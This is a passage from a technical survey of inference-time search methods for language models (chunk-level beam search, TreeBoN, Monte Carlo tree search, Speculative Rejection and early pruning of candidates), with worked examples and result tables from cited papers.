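4. Run the search on the same prompts and record the number of draws at each boundary. Accepted prefixes differ from ordinary ones, so the acceptance rate will shift. Lower the threshold where segments often reach the limit, and raise it where the first draw nearly always passes.

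## Tree and beam search over chunks

Blockwise best-of-n and segment resampling keep only one prefix, so any poor block they accept stays in the response. Beam search over blocks, which some papers call chunks, keeps the W best prefixes after each round and samples K continuations of each. These prefixes and continuations form a tree, so other papers call much the same procedure tree search.

### What extra prefixes add

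Keeping more prefixes protects the search against scoring errors. Suppose the scorer ranks the best prefix first in 60% of rounds and among the top four in 95%. After three rounds, a search that keeps one prefix still has the best one 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, while a search that keeps four has it 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time.

Keeping several prefixes can help even if the value function is exact. In the earlier example, prefix A leads to an answer worth 3 in 60% of cases, but prefix B has the higher V. A search with W = 1 therefore continues B and returns an answer worth 2. A search that keeps both prefixes and samples two continuations of each finds an answer worth 3 with probability 1 − 0.4² = 84% and otherwise returns one worth 2, for an average of 2.84.

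The drawback of keeping several prefixes is that each gets fewer continuations. With 16 candidates per round, a single prefix gets 16 continuations, while four prefixes get four each. If the scorer is accurate and continuations are expected to improve every prefix equally, keeping only the best prefix is better, because continuations of the second-best start from a lower score.

Splitting the candidates among more prefixes also limits drift. The search starts with W copies of the empty prefix, and each round produces K continuations of every survivor. A response y made of B blocks therefore appears among the final candidates at most W · K^B · π_ref(y) times on average. The search can't return y more often than it generates y, so

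KL(beam search ‖ base) ≤ log W + B · log K

For eight blocks and 16 candidates per round, the bound is 12.5 nats at W = K = 4 and 7.6 nats at W = 8 and K = 2. At W = 1 and K = 16, the tighter bound for blockwise best-of-n is 14.7 nats.

### Chunk-level beam search

Zhou and colleagues introduced chunk-level beam search in 2024. It follows the common loop from the first section, without lookahead, and ranks all WK candidates by the implicit reward of a pair of small models, one preference-tuned and one untuned. Finished responses stay in the comparison unchanged until all W responses are complete. The method then returns the one with the highest implicit reward.

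The method needs only samples from the base model, so it also works with commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities. If the small models use a different vocabulary, the software converts the candidates to text and tokenizes them again.

The main test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo compared each response with one of its own, and the win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, guided the search.

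| Base model | Unsteered | Zephyr pair: best-of-n, beam search | Tulu pair: best-of-n, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1%, 13.7% | 11.6%, 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6%, 19.1% | 16.7%, 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4%, 27.2% | 22.4%, 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6%, 37.9% | 36.0%, 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6%, 20.1% | 18.6%, 19.8% |

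Best-of-n and beam search used the same score and the same number of samples, so the difference between them comes from the search. On average, best-of-n added 1.8 points to the unsteered win rate, and beam search added another 1.7. Each win rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but beam search beat best-of-n in all ten. Two separate reward models agreed in every case.

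The tuned guides' own responses won only 13.2% and 9.5% of comparisons, yet the guides improved much stronger models. A likely reason is that the log-ratio isolates what preference tuning changed, so a small model can score a better answer higher even if it couldn't have generated that answer.

The searches used W = K = 4 and 30-token blocks on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and W = K = 2 on the 70-billion-parameter models. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues lengthened the blocks to 100 tokens because the commercial API reprocesses the whole text at every call.

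The best split between W and K depended on the task. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 pair as the guide and 16 candidates per round, the best setting was W = 1 and K = 16 for positive film reviews, and W = 8 and K = 2 for summaries of Reddit posts. Short blocks also suited the reviews, while blocks of intermediate length suited the summaries. Sentiment shows in almost every phrase, so a review's early score is a good guide to its final one. The quality of a summary depends more on what comes later, so it is more useful to keep several partial summaries in case the early scores are misleading.

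Beam search without a separate scorer had little effect. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary beam search using the base models' own probabilities, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate fell from 22.9% to 21.9%, and the other models' win rates changed little.

### Two scorers in one search

Some of the same researchers then combined two kinds of score. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, used the implicit reward to adjust each next-token probability and a learned value function to rank the blocks. With the Tulu pair, W = K = 2 and 30-token blocks, they compared several combinations on AlpacaEval 2.0:

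| Token steering | Block ranking | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| None | Implicit reward | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| Implicit reward | Implicit reward | 11.8% | 17.4% |
| None | Learned value function | 13.8% | 19.3% |
| Implicit reward | Learned value function | 16.5% | 20.7% |

The learned value function ranked blocks better than the implicit reward did. But it came from a Llama-3 reward model, while the Tulu pair is built on the older Llama-2, so the newer model may explain part of the advantage.

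Steering each token requires a shared vocabulary and running both small models at every token. In a timing test on the 70-billion-parameter model, steering added far more time than ranking the blocks did. Liu and colleagues conclude that beam search over blocks may be more efficient without token steering.

### TreeBoN

TreeBoN is a beam search with a wide first round. Qiu and colleagues designed it to generate exactly as many tokens as best-of-n. With their default settings and a limit of 384 tokens, it works as follows:

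1. The base model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. The search ranks them by a weighted implicit reward and keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of each survivor, again 96 tokens long, which brings the number of candidates back to 128.
4. The search repeats the ranking and branching until the tree has four layers.
5. The ordinary reward model picks the best of the 128 finished responses.

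Each layer has 128 × 96 = 12,288 tokens, so four layers have 49,152, the same number as 128 complete responses of 384 tokens. Qiu and colleagues also count the total computation as equal, with one scoring pass per token in both methods. Their formula omits the reward model's final pass over the finished responses, which could add as much as 50% to the total if, as they assume, scoring a token takes as much compute as generating one.

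The 128 finished responses are less varied than 128 independent ones. The first selection keeps 32 openings. Each can have up to four descendants among the 32 survivors of the second selection and up to 16 among the 32 survivors of the third, so the finished responses may come from as few as two openings.

The weighting makes this narrowing more likely. The implicit reward of the k-th token has weight 1/k, so the first 96 tokens have a total weight of 5.1, while tokens 193 to 288 have 0.4. A candidate with a strong opening can therefore pass the third selection even if its later text is weak.

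Similar branches are also a problem for masked diffusion models, which fill in several masked tokens at once. To make branches differ, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, vary both the tokens and the order in which the model reveals them. They found that scores from randomly sampled completions were too noisy for stable pruning, so their method completes the text deterministically before scoring it.

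TreeBoN's repeated selection can move the output further from the base model than best-of-128 does. The counting argument for beam search bounds the KL divergence at log(128 · 4³) = 9.0 nats, compared with 3.9 for best-of-128. Qiu and colleagues evaluated the method by win rates and solve rates, so their results don't show how far the output drifted.

### TreeBoN's results

Qiu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B models and had GPT-4 compare TreeBoN's responses with those of best-of-128, which used an ordinary reward model. They tested two DPO-tuned models as sources of the implicit reward. These are the average win rates over AlpacaFarm, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TutorEval, a set of questions about science textbooks:

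| Source of the implicit reward | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-iterative-DPO | 62.3% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.4% | 56.6% |

The highest result was 65% on TutorEval. The advantage shrank as responses got longer, and with one of the two tuned models it disappeared by 768 tokens.

Changing the shape of the tree made little difference. On AlpacaFarm with a 192-token limit, trees with three, four and five layers had win rates of 63.0%, 63.6% and 64.4%. At 384 tokens, the win rates were 58.5%, 62.2% and 62.5%. Reducing the number of children from four to two lowered the win rate by about 3 points at 192 tokens and 2 points at 384. Each win rate has a reported error of nearly 3 points.

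TreeBoN also won 55% of comparisons with best-of-128 when it started from only eight openings and used 6.3% of the compute. That result is partly due to the baseline, since best-of-128 was apparently little better than best-of-8 by GPT-4's ratings. The same small tree won 56% against best-of-8, so giving best-of-n sixteen times as many samples lowered TreeBoN's win rate by only about 2 points. The 55% win rate is also less than two standard errors above 50%.

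In another test, several methods used about as many tokens as best-of-16. At 192 tokens, TreeBoN won 63% of comparisons with best-of-n, CARDS won 51%, and speculative rejection, which stops weak candidates early, won 50%. At 384 tokens, their win rates were 55%, 50% and 49%.

The comparison probably makes CARDS look worse than it is. Qiu and colleagues reused the settings that Li and colleagues chose for LLaMA-7B and a different reward model. CARDS generated about 3,000 tokens for each response of up to 192 tokens. That is nearly 16 times the response length, compared with 6.5 times in its original test. The threshold was probably too high for the new reward model.

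### How much of the gain comes from the tree

TreeBoN differs from its baseline in both its search and its scorer. Qiu and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes on AlpacaFarm. The table shows win rates against best-of-128 with the ordinary reward model, where the implicit reward comes from LLaMA3-iterative-DPO.

| Search and scorer | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
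|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128, plain implicit reward | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| Best-of-128, weighted implicit reward | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Tree, weighted implicit reward | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

With the ordinary reward model, tree search had almost no advantage over best-of-n. At 192 tokens, best-of-128 with the plain implicit reward did as well as the full method, so a better scorer can explain the whole gain at that length. Tree search clearly helped at 384 tokens, where it improved on best-of-128 with the weighted reward by 10 points, but it added nothing at 768 tokens.

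Averaged over all four lengths and both tuned models, switching best-of-128 to the weighted implicit reward raised its win rate from 50% to 56.4%, and adding tree search raised it to 60.0%. On this evidence, the scorer contributed more than the search. A developer who already has a DPO-tuned model can therefore get much of TreeBoN's gain by using that model to rank complete responses.

Qiu and colleagues used only 100 prompts from each dataset and averaged three runs. They calculated their published error of 2.9 points as if these were 300 independent comparisons, so the true uncertainty is larger if the runs reused the same prompts. GPT-4 was the only judge for these comparisons.

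Results are mixed on mathematics, where software can check the answers. On GSM8K, TreeBoN solved 73% of problems at 576 tokens, compared with 64% for best-of-n, but the gap was only 2 points at 768 tokens. Qiu and colleagues also tested both methods with a process reward model scoring the solutions. The table shows the share of problems solved with 128 candidates.

| Base model | Limit | Best-of-128 | TreeBoN |
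|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-iterative-DPO | 192 tokens | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| LLaMA3-iterative-DPO | 384 tokens | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO | 192 tokens | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO | 384 tokens | 91.3% | 90.0% |

The tree gave a sizeable gain only when the token limit was so tight that many solutions didn't fit. Doubling the limit helped best-of-128 far more than adding a tree did. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain at 384 tokens to a performance ceiling, which is plausible at 97%. The test therefore can't show whether a tree helps on problems that are hard for reasons other than length.

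### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), used in the Go program AlphaGo, can return to branches it has passed over, whereas beam search cannot. It also uses results from deeper in the tree to revise the values of earlier choices.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied MCTS to models trained with PPO. PPO trains a value model alongside the language model to predict the reward from unfinished text, and developers usually discard it after training. The method, PPO-MCTS, puts that value model to use in a search that repeats four steps S times before it chooses each token:

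1. Select: starting from the current prefix, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n), until reaching a prefix that the search hasn't explored. Q is the branch's estimated value, p its probability under the language model, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant that controls exploration.
2. Expand: add the most probable next tokens as new branches.
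3. Evaluate: score the prefix with the value model.
4. Back up: update the visit counts and average values of every prefix on the path back to the start.

The decoder then usually picks the token with the most visits. In the unicorn example, let c be 1 and let both openings start at the value of the empty prefix, 1.8. "Yes" scores 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 and "No" scores 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the search tries "Yes" first. The value model gives "Yes" a 1, which lowers its selection score to 1.42, while the score for "No" rises to 2.37. The search now tries "No", finds a value of 3 and makes its later visits there. If every continuation of "No" turned out to be poor, their low values would reduce the value of "No" and the search would return to "Yes".

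The largest gains came from making short continuations positive or negative in tone, using GPT-2-large:

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO model, no search | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| PPO-MCTS, reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS, value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
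| PPO with nine times more training steps, no search | 86.3% | 4.12 |

The value model was useless for best-of-50, probably because PPO had not trained it to score finished text. Best-of-50 with the reward model is therefore the fairer baseline. PPO-MCTS still beat that baseline by 14.5 points, but training PPO for longer gave almost the same success rate as PPO-MCTS without any search, though the text was somewhat less fluent.

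Tree search improved on sampling directly from the value model's scores. With ten candidate tokens per step, direct sampling produced positive text 62.5% of the time, while MCTS reached 79.0% with ten simulations and 86.7% with fifty.

Liu and colleagues estimate that PPO-MCTS with S simulations per token is 2S times slower than ordinary sampling if the language and value models are the same size, because each simulation runs both models. Their tests used 10 to 50 simulations per token, which would make the search 20 to 100 times slower before any savings from reusing parts of the tree.

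The benefit was much smaller in ordinary chat. On HH-RLHF, with LLaMA-7B and 20 simulations per token, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and human raters gave PPO-MCTS a win rate 5 points higher than sampling without search. By the same estimate, the search takes about 40 times as long as sampling without it. The chat test had no best-of-n baseline.

### Monte Carlo tree search over chunks

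Searching over chunks reduces the number of decisions in the tree. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines MCTS with the scoring method of chunk-level beam search and explores more widely where the base model is uncertain.

W2S-AlignTree also passes the maximum of the values below a prefix back up the tree, whereas PPO-MCTS passes their average. The maximum suits a search that returns only its best response. In the example with prefixes A and B, averaging favours B, but the maximum favours A once the search has found the answer worth 3. Taking the maximum also passes on the largest overestimate, so the search depends more heavily on an accurate scorer.

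In tests on Llama-3-8B, scoring each prefix by the highest value among its continuations gave an average reward of 2.18 on summaries, compared with 1.46 when using their average value. On positive film reviews, the figures were 4.80 and 3.29. A separate reward model provided these rewards, so the gain was not limited to the scores from the pair of small models.

MCTS and chunk-level beam search are more closely matched. Ding and colleagues steered eight models on an instruction-following dataset and scored the responses with two reward models. MCTS had the highest score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Beam search won the other four, which covered both reward models on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two newest instruction-tuned models tested. The simpler beam search is therefore the better method to try first on models of that kind.

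## Stopping weak candidates early

Tree searches drop weak candidates and branch from the survivors to refill the pool. A simpler method starts with a very large pool and drops the weakest candidates in stages, without branching. It returns one of the responses that best-of-n would have completed, but stops generating most of the others partway through.

### Why best-of-n leaves memory unused

A language model generates each token using intermediate results from every earlier token. The software stores these results in GPU memory, in the KV cache, which grows with each token. Best-of-n completes every response, so n can't exceed the number of full-length responses that fit in memory at once. Memory fills up only at the last token, and on average about half of the cache space is empty. Much of the GPU's computing capacity is also idle, because a GPU generating few responses at a time spends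 most of its time reading from memory.

Sun and colleagues designed Speculative Rejection in 2024 to use this spare capacity:

1. Start with far more responses than could fit at full length, perhaps thousands.
2. Write all of them in parallel until memory is nearly full.
3. Score every prefix with an ordinary reward model.
4. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α, the rejection rate, which frees their memory.
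5. Repeat until the remaining responses end, and return the one with the highest reward.

With α set to zero, nothing is dropped and the method is best-of-n.

Speculative decoding has a similar name to Speculative Rejection, but its only purpose is to speed up generation. Like the faster version of lookahead, it uses a draft model, but it accepts or rejects the draft tokens by a rule that leaves the base model's output distribution unchanged. Speculative Rejection is designed to shift that distribution towards high-reward responses. The two can be combined by using speculative decoding to generate the candidates that Speculative Rejection prunes.

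### A worked schedule

Suppose a search starts with 1,024 responses, halves their number after 64, 128 and 256 tokens, and has a limit of 512 tokens. If every surviving response runs to the limit, the totals are:

| Tokens | Responses being written | Tokens generated | Tokens in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 65 to 128 | 512 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 129 to 256 | 256 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
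| 257 to 512 | 128 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Total | | 163,840 | |

Best-of-1,024 would generate 524,288 tokens, 3.2 times as many as the pruned search, and would need eight times the peak memory. The pruned search has the same peak memory as best-of-128 because it halves the pool each time the responses double in length. It generates as many tokens as best-of-320.

The schedule is a version of successive halving, a general method for dividing a budget among many candidates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes using it to choose settings for neural networks, where each round trains networks with the surviving settings for longer.

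Pruning can't push the KL divergence from the base model above the best-of-n bound for the starting pool, which is 5.93 nats for 1,024 responses. The bound holds for any rule that chooses one of n independent samples, and pruning only changes which sample the user sees.

### What Speculative Rejection achieved

Sun and colleagues tested Speculative Rejection on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. An H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 120 complete responses, so they ran best-of-120 on one GPU and doubled the number of GPUs each time they doubled n. With Llama-3-8B and a reward model built on Mistral-7B, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs (n between 1,920 and 3,840) to match the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one. One GPU could also run best-of-n in successive batches, but it would take 16 to 32 times as long.

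Lowering the rejection rate raised the final reward, because more candidates stayed in the pool until their scores became informative. Decoding also took slightly longer, because the reward model ran more often and the GPU generated more responses at once.

GPT-4-Turbo then compared the responses with those of best-of-120. A different reward model, ArmoRM, guided both methods.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
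|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

On Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection did about as well as best-of-960. On Llama-3-8B, it beat best-of-3,840 by 14 points in win rate, which is harder to explain because pruning can't raise the reward above that of best-of-n on the same starting pool. A larger starting pool probably doesn't explain the lead, since the win rate of best-of-n hardly changed between 480 and 3,840 samples. Chance may account for part of it, because a win rate from 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points. Selecting by prefix scores might also favour some quality that the final score doesn't measure, but the experiment didn't test this.

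Another test used the base model's own average log-probability as the reward. Across the three models, Speculative Rejection produced text with an average perplexity of 1.55, compared with 1.70 for best-of-3,840, and used about a fortieth of the GPU time. Some of the time saving came from running Speculative Rejection on a purpose-built engine and best-of-n on a standard library function.

These tests held hardware constant. The earlier comparison by Qiu and colleagues instead held the number of generated tokens roughly constant, and Speculative Rejection did no better than best-of-n. Its main advantage is filling memory that would otherwise be empty, and a small pool of candidates leaves most of that memory empty anyway.

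### Why short answers gain less

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the smallest gain in the table. Sun and colleagues explain that instruction-tuned models write shorter responses, which end after fewer rejection rounds.

If every response in the worked schedule ended at 120 tokens, only the first cut would occur. The search would generate 94,208 tokens and best-of-1,024 would generate 122,880, which is 1.3 times as many instead of 3.2 times. Best-of-n could also fit 546 of these responses into the same memory, so pruning would less than double the starting pool instead of multiplying it by eight.

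Increasing the pool from 120 to 3,840 samples also helped the instruction-tuned model less, raising its win rate by 3 points, compared with 26 points for Mistral-7B.

### Losing the eventual winner

Pruning harms the final output only when it drops the response that would have been selected. Most pruning mistakes are harmless because they drop responses the user would never have seen, such as the 40th-best.

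The earlier toy model of token-by-token scores gives a rough estimate of the risk of discarding the best response. In this model, the correlation between prefix score and final score is 0.35, 0.50 and 0.71 at the three cuts in the worked schedule. The best of 1,024 responses typically scores 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The first halving discards it about 11% of the time, and the three halvings together discard it about 17% of the time.

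Pruning the best response usually does little harm, because the runner-up scores only about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The pruned search returns a response about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.9 for best-of-320, which generates the same number of tokens. If the prefix scores were pure noise, however, pruning would leave 128 random responses, the best of which would average only 2.6, so best-of-320 would be a better use of the tokens.

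The next table gives the chance that a single cut drops the best of 1,024 responses, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Correlation at the cut | Drop 25% | Drop 50% | Drop 75% | Drop 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3% | 11% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 3% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.70 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

Cutting 1,024 responses to 128 in one step at 64 tokens would lose the best response half the time. Halving the number of responses three times also leaves 128, but loses the best one only 17% of the time and uses a third more tokens.

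### A bound on the risk

Cheshmi and colleagues proved a bound on this risk in 2025. With N candidates, the probability of dropping the eventual best is at most

(N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/4σ²)

Here Δ is the smallest difference in expected prefix score between the best candidate and any other, and σ is the size of the random noise in the scores. The proof assumes that the noise is independent between candidates and rarely takes extreme values. It also assumes that expected prefix scores rank the candidates in the same order as expected final scores.

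The paper describes the risk as falling exponentially with prefix length. Length affects the bound through Δ and σ, though it doesn't appear explicitly in the formula. If each token adds the same amount δ to the gap and independent noise of size s, then after τ tokens the gap Δ is τδ and the noise σ is s√τ. The exponent becomes −τδ²/(4s²), so the bound falls exponentially with τ.

The bound is informative only when the gap is large. With 64 candidates, a gap of four times the noise gives a bound above 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A gap of five times the noise gives 12%, and six times gives 0.8%. In a large pool, the best two candidates are often nearly equal, so the gap Δ is tiny. The bound is also pessimistic because it counts any candidate overtaking the best one as a failure, even if the best one still makes the cut.

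### Early rejection in mathematics

In the same paper, Cheshmi and colleagues tested early rejection inside a beam search over reasoning steps. The search generates the first τ tokens of each candidate step, scores them with a process reward model, and completes only the most promising steps. They report that this reduced compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, without lowering accuracy.

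The detailed results support that claim only for some settings. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, with total compute in brackets (in units of 10^18 operations).

| Base model and candidates | No early rejection | Cut at 32 tokens | Cut at 64 tokens | Cut at 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.2% (5.0) | 39.6% (1.7) | 42.0% (1.5) | 45.5% (0.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.4% (202) | 47.2% (189) | 51.2% (185) | 51.3% (139) |
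| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.7% (14.0) | 45.9% (2.4) | 53.9% (2.1) | 55.2% (1.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.8% (536) | 55.6% (355) | 59.3% (263) | 66.1% (195) |

Cutting at 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points in every row. Cutting at 128 tokens left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged and raised Qwen's. The later cut also took less compute, even though the search generated more text before scoring. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute the saving to better selection, since a poor candidate that survives can lead to a long, useless continuation. They suggest Qwen gained because it tends to write long, exploratory solutions, and dropping the weak ones made room for new candidates.

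Stopping weak candidates later sometimes lowers accuracy more than stopping them earlier. On a set of SAT mathematics questions, with Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, stopping them at 128 tokens lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, while stopping them at 64 usually lowered it by 2 points or less.

### When a score gap justifies deletion

Scoring the same candidate many times averages out independent noise but not a consistent mistake. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAC-CF* that deleting a candidate therefore requires stronger evidence than ranking it. A ranking error does little harm if the search can return to the lower-ranked candidate, but a deleted candidate is lost unless the search happens to generate it again.

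Suppose a scorer's average error on any candidate is at most L in either direction, and repeated scoring has removed all the random noise. If two candidates differ in true value by Δ, the worst case is that the scorer rates the better one L too low and the other L too high, so the observed gap is Δ − 2L. The ranking is certain to be right if Δ exceeds 2L.

Deleting a candidate safely is harder than ranking it correctly because it must rely on the observed gap. Scoring errors alone can produce a gap of up to 2L, so the search should delete a candidate only if the observed gap is larger. Errors can also shrink a true difference Δ by up to 2L, so the observed gap is certain to exceed 2L only if Δ exceeds 4L. With L = 1, a true difference of 3 is enough to rank two candidates correctly but may not be enough to justify deleting one.

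Stopping weak candidates early can discard the right one. In the game of 24, for example, players combine four numbers to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, a search considers three first moves, which receive average scores of 82, 80 and 76. If it keeps only the top two, it discards 8/8 = 1, the only move that leads to a solution, (7 − 1) × 4 = 24.

Qian and colleagues measured how persistent such errors can be on 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities each, using a 14-billion-parameter language model to score possible next cities. When the best next city was not the nearest one, the best city's average rank was 5.11, whether the model scored each option once or 16 times. With 16 scores per option, keeping the top four discarded the best city 64% of the time, and keeping the top six discarded it 39%.

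### Calibrating the gap

Qian and colleagues replace a fixed number of survivors with a score gap measured in advance:

1. Run the search without the new pruning rule on a set of practice tasks, and record every score.
2. Use a checker to find which candidates led to a correct solution.
3. At each decision where at least one candidate did, measure how far the best-scoring of these fell below the leader. Record the largest such gap for each task.
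4. Set the threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of these gaps.
5. In use, delete only candidates that trail the leader by more than the threshold.

For a new task of the same kind, this keeps at least one route to a solution at every such decision with probability at least 95%. The guarantee covers only the path that the original search would have taken, and pruning can send the search down a different one. A new scorer, search method or type of task needs a new threshold.

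This caution limits the savings. Averaged over three kinds of task and five search methods, the rule cut model requests by 6% to 9% and tokens by 7% to 10%. Average task performance was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher, with a clear gain only at the two smaller of the four budgets. On the game of 24, success fell by 1 to 2 points. Speculative Rejection saves much more because it stops candidates even when there is a real chance that one of them would have turned out best. That risk is often reasonable in chat, where the second-best response is nearly as good, but it is more serious in a puzzle with one solution.

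Some pruning is safe because it removes only candidates that ordinary beam search would have dropped anyway. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon et al., 2026) speeds up beam search by letting candidates that finish a step early start the next one before the others catch up. If the search keeps k candidates per step, it can stop extending a candidate as soon as k others have scored higher on that step.

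### Repairing a candidate instead of dropping it

Discarding a response that starts well but ends badly also discards its good beginning. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts complete candidates into three groups by rank. It keeps the top group, discards the bottom one, and rewrites each middle candidate after the first point where its reward falls. In the paper's tests on mathematics, science, question answering and chat, the method beat Speculative Rejection at small budgets and roughly matched best-of-n with fewer tokens.

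The method's weak point is how it chooses where to rewrite. An ordinary reward model can give a low score to a sound prefix, as with the explanation of variance whose score dropped at the colon before a formula. The method would then rewrite text that didn't need changing.

### Pruning long reasoning

For reasoning models, a search often ends in a vote among the surviving solutions, so pruning can raise accuracy as well as save compute. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 solutions per problem, stopped them after 2,048 tokens and finished only eight. Random pruning, which leaves the average accuracy of the solutions unchanged, gives a baseline of 30.1% on AIME 2024 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

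| How the search chose the eight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Removing solutions with similar text | 26.3% |
| The model's own confidence | 32.9% |
| A separate trained judge | 32.5% |
| A small trained module that reads the model's internal state | 37.9% |

Removing similar solutions did worse than random choice, so a pruning rule that sounds sensible can do harm. The trained module did best and generated 74% fewer tokens than finishing all 64 solutions. The earlier *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024) also uses the model itself as the scorer. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict partway through a response whether starting again would produce a better one. Stopping 75% of the responses saved 56% of the tokens with very little loss of quality. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) goes further and keeps a single candidate after one early comparison.

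Running out of memory is still a useful trigger for pruning. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning traces spent about 40% of their time waiting for memory. Their method drops the weakest trace whenever memory fills up. On AIME 2025, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it took 675 seconds per problem, compared with 1,430 for finishing all 64 traces and taking a vote. A rival method that stopped low-confidence traces generated 26% fewer tokens but took 38% longer. A developer who cares mainly about waiting time should therefore measure it directly.

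### Setting the first cut, the rate and the number of rounds

The first cut is the riskiest because the scores are least reliable then. In the toy model, the correlation reaches 0.5 after a quarter of the response but 0.8 only after 64% of it, when stopping saves little computation. A quarter of the typical response length is a reasonable starting point for the first cut. In Speculative Rejection, the size of the starting pool determines when the first cut happens, since doubling the pool halves the length at which memory fills. A developer should therefore choose the earliest acceptable cut, then start with as many responses as fit in memory up to that point.

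Dropping half the candidates is a sensible default. In the table above, at a correlation of 0.5, halving has a 3% risk of dropping the winner, compared with 14% for dropping three quarters. If the measured correlation is nearer 0.35, dropping a quarter carries about the same risk as halving does at 0.5. Bi and colleagues found that the best share to keep falls as the budget or the prefix grows. Under their fitted rule, that share is about 10% for one task with responses of roughly 8,650 tokens and 30% for another with roughly 12,000. The fit comes from one model and two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence for other tasks.

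The memory limit determines the number of rounds. If memory holds 128 full-length responses and the search starts with 1,024, it must halve the candidates three times. If it makes each cut when the responses have doubled in length since the last one, memory fills up again after each cut. Finished responses need no further generation, so the search can set them aside and rank only the unfinished ones.

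If it is unclear when to make the first cut, Hyperband runs several successive-halving schedules, some with many candidates and early cuts and others with fewer candidates and later cuts. Developers can compare the same schedules with less computation by using recorded scores.

### Auditing the cuts

Pruning hides its own mistakes, because nobody sees how a dropped response would have ended. The remedy is to finish some of them:

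1. Take 99 typical prompts and generate 128 complete responses to each with pruning turned off. At 512 tokens per response, this takes at most about 6.5 million tokens.
2. Score every response at each possible cut and at the end. Software can then replay any schedule on these records without generating more text.
3. For each schedule, record how often it drops the winner, how much final reward it loses and how many tokens it saves. Compare its reward with that of best-of-n at the same number of tokens, which the same records can supply.
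4. For each prompt, find how far the eventual winner trailed the leader at each cut, and take the largest gap. The 95th smallest of the 99 gaps is a threshold in the style of PAC-CF. Where memory allows, keep every candidate within that gap of the leader.

The audit should continue after release, because users' requests change. On a small share of requests, the software can finish one in 32 of the dropped responses after the user has received an answer. In the worked schedule, this means finishing 28 responses and using about 7% more tokens for each audited request. Under the toy model, only about one audited request in 150 would reveal a dropped response that beats the one returned, so counting such cases is a slow way to detect a problem. Comparing the average final reward of the dropped responses with that of the survivors is faster. If the difference shrinks towards zero, the cuts have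 become little better than random.

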